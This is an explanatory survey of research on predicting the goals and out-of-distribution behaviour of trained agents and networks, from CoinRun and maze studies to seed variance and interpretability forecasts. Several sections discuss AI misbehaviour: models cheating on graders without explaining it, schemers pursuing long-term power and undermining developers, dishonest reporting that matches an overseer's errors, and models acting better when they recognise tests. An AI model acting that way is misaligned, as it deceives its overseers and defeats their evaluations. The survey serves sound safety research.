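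Checking only a model's written reasoning would miss many exploits. In Thaman's benchmark, models with visible reasoning did not explain 28% of their exploits. For the rest, the reasoning often presented cheating as a sensible way to save time, so searching it for signs of guilt wouldn't work well either.

People can't read every trajectory, so Thaman used fixed rules to flag suspicious actions, such as opening the grader's files. He checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms. He also checked 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits, but a sample of 50 could contain none even if nearly 6% of unflagged runs involved cheating. That rate would be higher than the standard exploit rates the benchmark reports for eight of the 13 models.

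## Predicting which goal an agent has learned

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. If two goals lead to the same actions in every training situation, the agent may learn either one, and we can't tell which from its reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. It can lead to goal misgeneralisation, where the agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

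### A coin that was always in the same place

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives its only reward for collecting a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

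Counting collected coins is a poor way to test whether an agent has learned to seek the coin, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for the coin, and more variety helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level even though its training coins appeared only in the rightmost 20%. Levels with varied coin positions work like the mismatched pictures in the bird example, because they are the only ones where an agent can run to the end and miss the reward.

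Even the description "runs to the end" covers more than one goal. The agent might be moving right or heading for the wall that stood beside the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent went straight through the wall all 114 times it got there, so "move right" was the better description.

The agent also had a critic, a second output that estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin, and someone who inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

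### Wrong goals and lost skills

In a new situation, an agent that has lost its skills gets stuck or dies, while an agent with the wrong goal still avoids the obstacles but arrives somewhere its designers didn't intend. Langosco and colleagues argue that the second failure may be more dangerous, because the agent can use its abilities to reach very bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

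They also propose a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path: the agent was heading for some goal, or it followed a fixed rule linking what it sees to what it does. The test averages the path's probability over a list of possible goals for the first explanation and over many such rules for the second. If the path is more probable under the goal explanation and the reward is low, the agent has the wrong goal.

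The researchers tried this on paths they generated on a 20-by-20 grid. The test gave a 99.99% probability that a goal-directed agent had produced the paths that led reliably to the goal's old position, and a 6.7% probability for paths that moved at random until they met a memorised route. The test separates the two failures well here, but it needs a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

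"Goal" here describes an agent's behaviour. An agent that moves right whenever it can would have a goal in this sense even if it didn't search over plans, and Langosco and colleagues say that their results don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

### Offering agents a choice of objects

CoinRun shows that an agent can learn an unintended goal, but an investigator would like to predict which goal it will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that see a small maze as an image and move through it one square at a time. An agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for every other step.

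The training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), giving 12 combinations. Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black object. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

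For the test, they added the colour green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They put each pair in mazes, ran each agent 100 times, and recorded which object it reached first, if any. The agents had only seen one object at a time, so nothing in their training determined how they should choose between two.

The choices mostly fitted a single ranking. Brown and Young gave each object a score, as chess federations do for players. The difference between two objects' scores determines the probability that an agent chooses one over the other. If an agent prefers a red cross to a red ring 76% of the time, and the red ring to a black ring 76% of the time, the scores imply that it should prefer the red cross to the black ring about 91% of the time.

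They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often. This figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

Consistent choices make an agent's behaviour easier to predict, but they don't show that the agent compares the two objects internally. A network that reacts separately to colour and shape and adds up the reactions would also produce a consistent ranking.

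### Shape, colour and earlier goals

On average, shape attracted agents more strongly than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects. But the pattern depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and was only weakly attracted to diamonds. Black attracted agents less than any other training feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

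Langosco and colleagues got the opposite result in a different maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape. The two studies used different networks and objects, so neither result supports a general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross was still strongly attracted to blue objects and to diamonds, which someone who knew only the last training goal would not have predicted.

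When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage of training also affected what the agent learned in the second. An agent that already valued red before training on a red cross came to value red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. This resembles gradient starvation, because the agent can already reach the new goal by following its colour and has little left to learn from the shape. When the goals had no feature in common, Brown and Young found no strong effect of training order.

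### Simulating how preferences form

Brown and Young used these observations to build a predictive model, which they call latent policy gradients. It simulates training with ten adjustable numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million weights.

1. Describe each object by its features. A red cross has the features "red" and "cross", and there are ten features in all.
2. Calculate a value for each feature from the ten adjustable numbers, and add the values of an object's two features to get the object's value.
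3. Convert values into probabilities. An object's probability is e^value, divided by the sum of e^value for both objects plus 1. The 1 stands for reaching neither object.
4. Simulate a training stage by repeatedly adjusting the ten numbers so that the simulated agent becomes more likely to reach its training goal. An extra term discourages complete certainty, so the goal's value settles at a fixed level.
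5. Start the next stage with the numbers from the last one.

Brown and Young's saliency matrix is a table of constants that determines how fast each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the others. They fitted these constants, the settling level and a starting value to the observed choices of many agents. This gave 57 constants in total, which are the same for every agent.

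Suppose the cross feature gains value twice as fast as red or diamond, features don't affect each other, all values start at zero, and each stage ends when the goal's value reaches 1.2. Training on a red cross then gives 0.4 to red and 0.8 to cross. Training on a red diamond instead gives 0.6 to each of its features. If training on a red cross follows, the red cross starts with a value of 0.6 because it is red. Red then gains 0.2 and cross gains 0.4 of the remaining 0.6.

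| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Both agents had a red cross as their last goal, but they should respond differently when offered a red ring and a black cross, assuming that rings and black have no value. The agent trained only on red crosses should prefer the black cross. The agent trained first on red diamonds should prefer the red ring, choosing it 47% of the time, the black cross 32% of the time, and neither 21% of the time.

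The example also shows why old goals persist. The second agent's value for diamonds stays at 0.6 throughout the second stage because the mazes no longer contain diamonds, so the agent would earn no extra reward if it stopped valuing them.

### How well the simulation predicts new agents

Brown and Young measured the distance between predicted and observed choices, where zero is a perfect prediction. In one test, they fitted the constants to three quarters of the training sequences and predicted the choices for the rest. In a harder test, they fitted the constants only to agents with one stage of training and predicted the choices of agents with two.

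| Prediction method | Error on held-out training sequences | Error on two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same model, with all stages treated as simultaneous | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same model, with only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The harder test is the best evidence for the model, because the model's constants came from agents that had never changed goals. The model is still less accurate than scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices, which reach an error of 0.092 but require observing the agent first. Across the full data, latent policy gradients covered nearly four fifths of the distance between equal guessing and those fitted scores.

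The version that ignores the order of stages does almost as well on held-out sequences. Order clearly affects some agents, but it explains little of the variation, and Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not fully capture how order affects agents. The earlier goals matter much more than their order, as the large errors of the last-stage version show.

The experiments used only a toy maze, one network design, one training algorithm and at most two stages of training. Each training sequence was run with only one seed, so we can't tell how much two agents with the same history would differ. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. It could not represent an agent that likes red crosses and blue rings but dislikes red rings and blue crosses, because it gives both pairs the same total value.

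The researchers also built the objects from a known list of features. Someone studying a language model would have to discover which features matter, then observe enough similar models to fit the constants. Brown and Young hope to understand how several stages of training shape a language model's values, but their results so far apply only to mazes.

### Choosing levels that expose the wrong goal

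If the training levels influence which goal an agent learns, developers may be able to choose levels that favour the intended goal. In CoinRun, researchers knew which feature to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for finding useful levels when developers don't know what the wrong goal might be.

Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 999 of every 1,000 levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.999 points. If training gets only to within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy with the wrong goal can come acceptably close to the best average whenever the levels that distinguish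 the two goals are rare enough. The theorem shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible in such cases, but not how likely it is.

Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. A program called an adversary looks for training levels with high regret, and the agent trains to reduce that regret. The corner-seeking mouse has no regret in the 999 ordinary levels and a regret of about 1 in the other. An ideal adversary would keep showing it levels like that one until it went to the cheese. The researchers prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its reward will stay within that margin of the best possible however the mix of levels changes.

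Real adversaries are not ideal, so the team compared several in three small grid worlds, varying the share of revealing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

- With the cheese usually in the corner, ordinary training learned the wrong goal until about 10% of levels put it elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares.
- With the cheese usually on a dish, ordinary training needed about 1% of levels to separate the two.
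- In the third world, agents collect keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in ordinary levels and plentiful in revealing ones, where an agent that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting too many. Ordinary training again needed about 10%.

In CoinRun, it was enough for 2% of levels to be revealing, so these results don't support a single safe share for every task. The most successful method kept a collection of high-regret levels, made small edits to them, and calculated regret exactly. Agents trained with it avoided the wrong goal in all three worlds, even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels was revealing.

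Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible reward in each level, which the team could work out because the mazes were simple. A more practical method uses the best reward the agent has achieved in that level instead. Suppose a level has three chests, but the agent has never opened more than one and now opens one every time. Its estimated regret would be zero, even though it misses two chests every time. In the keys world, errors like this made the level-editing method do worse than ordinary training.

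The adversary also has to find or create a revealing level. When the original mix contained none, the level-editing method could succeed only if its edits could produce them. And the reward has to be correct in those rare levels, which designers have probably thought about least.

### Motives that earn the same reward

The maze agents knew nothing about how researchers had trained them. A more capable system might know how it was trained, and its goals could then concern the training process itself. Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model for such cases in December 2025. Their argument is theoretical and includes no experiment measuring how often each kind of motive arises.

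The model's premise is that training keeps the internal patterns that produce actions leading to their own selection. For example, a motive might lead an AI to write code that passes tests. The code earns reward, the reward strengthens the motive, and the motive then influences what the AI does after release. *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three main families of motives that could do equally well in this process.

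| Family | What the AI aims for | Why this earns reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | selection itself, or something close to it, such as reward | earning reward leads to selection |
| Schemers | something that selection makes possible, such as long-term power | selection is a means to the later goal |
| Kludges | a mixture of proxies, such as passing visible tests and flattering users | the proxies go together with reward in training |

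Schemers in this sense include the deceptively aligned systems that Hubinger and colleagues described. All three families might cheat on a coding test when that earns more reward, so we can't tell from the cheating which motive caused it. They should behave differently when their aims require different actions.

Redwood Research suggests an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training in an isolated environment. An AI that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to the maximum, even though developers may then decide not to release it. A schemer should refuse, because it needs to be released to pursue its later goal. A kludge is harder to predict, because its proxies fitted the training tasks and may not clearly favour either response to such an unusual offer.

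Refusal would not prove that the AI has good motives. An AI that wants to influence what happens after release, which the essay calls an influence-seeker, would refuse for the same reason as a schemer. An AI might also refuse because it doesn't believe the offer, and training it on such tests could teach it to disbelieve them. The essay argues that if developers keep removing the motives they can detect, they may end up with motives that are harder to detect.

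When different families of goals earn equal reward in training, predicting which one an agent has learned depends on other influences, such as simplicity. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have one aim that applies everywhere. But a schemer also has to reason that selection serves its long-term goal, and the essay suggests that this extra step might fade because it never improves performance in training.

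The maze experiment gives a weak reason to doubt that unused parts of a network fade. Agents stayed attracted to blue through 3 million steps of training on other colours, although the attraction earned them no reward. This suggests that training may leave in place a motive that doesn't reduce reward. But a colour preference in a small network is much simpler than a chain of reasoning, so the result doesn't settle what would happen to a schemer.

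### What the model leaves out

The model's proponents say that it leaves out an AI's own reflection, which might be the main influence on its motives. An AI that thinks about its aims, or shares memories with other copies of itself, could change those aims after training. The proponents compare this with human culture, which explains much of human motivation that natural selection doesn't. The model also simplifies the specific ways a motive could arise, and Redwood Research adds that real motives will probably be mixed. A small long-term ambition might have little effect on an honest test but still lead an AI to undermine its developers when the risk of detection is low.

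Another reply is that training and deployment may not be clearly separate. Developers monitor released models and may train on some of their outputs, so a model can be in use and in training at the same time. Even a well-intentioned model has reason to consider who will check its work and what they can do about it. On this view, it is more natural for an AI to learn to consider what oversight applies than whether it has been deployed.

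Redwood Research partly allows for this by distinguishing two kinds of fitness-seeker. One acts as if it might be in training, however strong the evidence against it, so it might behave the same way for years after release. The other gives its remaining motives more influence as it becomes more confident that training is over, so its behaviour could change as soon as it concluded that nobody would modify it. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to vary how likely the AI thinks its actions are to affect its training, and the result would depend on whether the AI believed what it was told.

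## Forecasting behaviour outside the training distribution

Once an investigator has some idea of a network's strategy, the next step is to predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. The investigator should write down the prediction, with a probability, before seeing the result.

1. List the strategies that would do well in training.
2. Find inputs on which those strategies give different answers, as in a conflict test.
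3. Train networks with the same recipe from several seeds, and test each one on these inputs.
4. Inspect the network to see which strategy it contains and whether anything overrides it, as Leela's last layers override some winning moves.
5. State a probability for each possible answer.
6. Score the forecast after the network has answered.

Suppose an investigator trains ten networks from different random seeds and six follow the shortcut. To estimate the probability that an eleventh will follow it, Laplace's rule of succession adds two imaginary networks, one that follows the shortcut and one that doesn't, which gives (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 58%. The rule assumes that every possible share of shortcut-followers was equally likely before the tests. On that assumption, there is a 95% chance that the true share is between about 31% and 83%, so ten networks still leave a lot of uncertainty.

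More tests of one network improve the forecast for that network only. If the first network follows the shortcut on 970 of 1,000 conflicting inputs, the same rule gives a probability of 971/1,002, or 97%, that it will do so on the next one, but the forecast for the eleventh network stays at 58%. If the investigator had trained only the first network, the forecast for a second would be (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%, and more tests of the first would not change it.

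One way to score a forecast is the Brier score, (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 58% forecast scores 0.17 if the eleventh network follows the shortcut and 0.34 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Even if exactly 58% of networks follow the shortcut, forecasting 58% for each one will average 0.243 over many networks, which is only slightly better than forecasting 50%. To do much better, the investigator needs evidence that distinguishes the networks that follow the shortcut from those that don't.

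### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured how much networks can differ when they share a training procedure. They trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one MNLI sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

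On ordinary MNLI examples, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two networks gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, the word-overlap test. The networks differed most on sentence pairs where the second sentence uses only words from the first, rearranged, and doesn't follow from it.

| Type of conflicting pair | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
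|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The original HANS study reported 0% accuracy for BERT on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. That was the bottom of a wide range, and someone with a luckier seed could have reported that BERT usually gets these pairs right. For passives, testing a single network would have been enough for a good forecast, because all 100 networks failed. The number of seeds an investigator needs therefore depends on the inputs as well as the training procedure.

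More training probably wouldn't make the networks converge on the same solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the networks that did well on these pairs and the ones that did badly lie in separate basins of the training loss. Gradient descent would have to pass through higher loss to get from one basin to the other, and nothing in the training data pushes it to do so.

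### Underspecified training

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports similar differences in image recognition, medicine and other fields. It calls a training recipe underspecified if the recipe can produce many networks that do equally well on data like the training data. It distinguishes this from cases where the shortcut is more accurate in training than the intended rule, so every well-trained network should use it. Comparing networks trained with different seeds helps to tell these cases apart. If all the networks fail in the same way, as BERT did on passives, the data or the architecture probably favours the shortcut. If only some fail, the recipe does not determine which rule a network learns.

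The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from different seeds. They also ran the last stage of training 30 times for BiT, a larger pretrained model. The table gives the mean accuracy for each kind of test image, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
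| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks varied about 24 times as much between seeds on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The larger model was more accurate on every test, but its accuracy still varied much more on some altered images than on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images had no clear correlation with accuracy on altered ones, so choosing the seed with the best ordinary score wouldn't have helped to find a network that did well on altered images.

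D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the seed for the last stage of training. The networks' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The researchers also compared how well two of the networks' predicted probabilities matched the true rates of disease. The two networks were nearly identical on this measure for the four familiar camera types and clearly different for the new one.

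Some of the variation between seeds comes from the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs of the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase-recognition task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points on the test set, but the estimate for an unlimited supply of similar examples was 0.21 points, so most of the apparent difference between seeds was luck with particular test items. Such luck can't explain the HANS results, where the standard deviation on swapped subjects and objects was 17 points. HANS has about 1,000 pairs of each type, so chance would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point.

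### Predicting a rule from attention

Networks trained from different random seeds can follow different rules on unfamiliar inputs, so it would help to be able to tell which rule a network will follow by looking inside it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on 270 small transformers that classify strings of brackets. Every string in the training data satisfied both of two rules or neither. The counting rule accepts a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. Training included no strings like ")(", which satisfies the counting rule but fails the nesting rule.

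All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on data like the training data, but they followed different rules on the new strings. The team used only strings like those in training to look for attention heads that distinguish positions where more brackets have closed than opened. They predicted that any network with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head gave the nesting answer on most of the new strings. But only 68% of the networks that followed the nesting rule had one. Finding the head was therefore strong evidence that a network followed the nesting rule, but its absence was much weaker evidence that the network didn't.

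Eighteen of the 90 one-layer networks accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket. Nobody would have listed this rule among the strategies that fit the training data, because it would have failed on half of the negative examples. The networks didn't use it on the training data. Li and colleagues suggest that it was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 18 networks were trained without weight decay.

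### When the clue is not the cause

Li and colleagues also tested whether the heads caused the behaviour they predicted. They replaced the attention patterns with uniform attention, which weights every earlier position equally, and measured the effect on the new strings. Some heads always attended more to the positions that break the nesting rule, and networks with these heads followed the rule less after the change. Other heads switched which positions they attended to more, depending on how the string ended. Networks with these heads followed the rule more after the change, so the heads had been reducing rule-following even though their presence predicted it.

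The second result holds when the team sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. But when the team sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is what the forecast uses, removing either kind tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads that switched their preference on familiar strings behaved like the first kind on the new ones.

Ablation on familiar data would also have been a poor guide to behaviour on new strings. Uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar data by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A head that can be removed without changing results on familiar strings could easily still matter on new ones.

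### Whether inspection improves the forecast

The training recipe can also predict which rule a network will follow, so Li and colleagues compared how well each of the two kinds of evidence identified the nesting networks. They measured this with AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Evidence | Other networks with the same recipe available | Recipe not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
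| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When a network was trained with a familiar recipe, knowing how earlier networks had behaved was more useful for predicting its behaviour than inspecting it. Inspection still helped when the recipe was unfamiliar, but knowing the recipe was almost useless. Like forecasts based on earlier networks, Brown and Young's maze-preference model predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone.

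A second experiment shows what inspecting networks' internals adds when all the networks are trained the same way. The researchers studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions and differ essentially only in their random seeds. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should move "does" to the front, but a model that always moves the first auxiliary verb will move "doesn't". The researchers looked for an attention head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary in ordinary sentences.

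The published figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models (67%) mostly followed the correct rule, including 45 of the 59 with the head (76%) and 8 of the 20 without it (40%). Forecasting 67% for every model gives a Brier score of 0.22, and using the separate rates for models with and without the head lowers it to 0.20. This improvement is small, and slightly overstated because the rates were calculated from the same models being forecast. Removing the heads barely changed the models' behaviour, so here too the feature that predicted the behaviour was not clearly a cause of it.

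Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, report better results for larger image classifiers. For each class, such as "dog", they extract the circuit the network uses in each kind of training image, for example photographs and cartoons. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average for different classes. A network that recognises dogs in the same way in photographs and cartoons should also recognise them better in sketches.

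They ranked 48 classifiers by this circuit score and compared the ranking with accuracy on a kind of image left out of training. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the rank correlation was 0.88. Ranking by ordinary accuracy on the kinds of image used in training gave 0.73. On two larger collections, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.79 for the circuit score, and 0.68 and 0.62 for ordinary accuracy.

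The method needs several kinds of training image. With only one, the correlation fell to between about 0.39 and 0.52. The proof that the ranking becomes reliable with more kinds assumes that more robust networks have higher scores, which Banerjee and colleagues checked in experiments but didn't prove. The 48 classifiers differed in architecture, training objective and regularisation, but the team fixed the random seeds, so the result doesn't show that the score can rank networks that differ only in seed. The score predicts how often a network will be right, but not which wrong answers it will give.

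*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should use forecasts to choose between competing accounts of a mechanism. In its example, from machine translation, one account is that the model uses a person's profession as a stand-in for gender, and the other is that it uses gender directly. Both findings are reproducible, but they predict different translations for unfamiliar inputs. A researcher who wants to correct the model should test those predictions first, because the two accounts require different corrections.

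### What behaviour can't settle

Perfect knowledge of an agent's behaviour in training may not be enough to predict what it will do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this holds even if we know what the agent is trying to maximise, it always picks the option it expects to be best, and it correctly predicts the effects of its options in the training environment.

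In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. For these patients, A always works and B works half the time. After training, the AI has to treat patients who all take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure healthy.

The training data don't show how either treatment would work in the other 60% of patients if their blood pressure were healthy. The AI could estimate that either treatment would work for all of them or for none. Its estimate of the overall success rate could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100% for A and from 20% to 80% for B. These ranges overlap, so we can't rule out either choice. If 90% of the training patients had healthy blood pressure, the ranges would be 90% to 100% for A and 45% to 55% for B, and we could be sure that the AI would choose A. Forecasts from behaviour become possible as training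 covers more of the new situation.

The problem is harder if we also don't know the agent's goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers an AI that labels computer code as correct or faulty and earns a reward when a human engineer agrees. The AI might report what it believes about the code or what the engineer would conclude. If the engineer is right about every piece of training code, both rules earn full reward. They differ only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

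The paper proves that if the engineer would make mistakes outside training, then training that rewards only behaviour can't guarantee the honest rule, even when the feedback during training is perfect. If the engineer makes mistakes during training and the AI can learn to predict them, every agent that earns the highest possible reward will report the engineer's conclusions, because honest answers sometimes lose reward.

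The proof that the guarantee fails assumes that the AI performs as well as possible whatever happens to its environment, and that training isn't biased towards any of the agents that do so. Gradient descent is biased, for example towards simplicity, so we can't infer from the proof how likely the dishonest rule is. The proof also doesn't cover methods that look inside the network. Developers can write some subtle faults themselves to create test cases where they know the answer and the engineer doesn't, but they can't do this for faults that no person would understand.

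### Models that recognise tests

All these forecasts assume that a network behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a language model that can tell the two apart may behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it sees no sign of a test, and never when it recognises one. If it recognises 80% of tests, developers will measure a rate of 2%. If further training raises recognition to 95% and changes nothing else, the measured rate will fall to 0.5%, even though the model will misbehave as often in use as before.

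Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI encountered this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 study. They trained OpenAI's o3 to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Experimentally raising this awareness made covert actions rarer, and lowering it made them more common. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that recognising the tests explained part of the improvement.

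A network may behave differently when it recognises a test, and training more networks from different random seeds wouldn't solve this problem, since every network trained with the same recipe might recognise the same tests. Investigators can instead vary how closely a test resembles real use and see whether the rate of misbehaviour changes. If the rate rises as the tests become more realistic, they should forecast a higher rate for real use than any they have measured.
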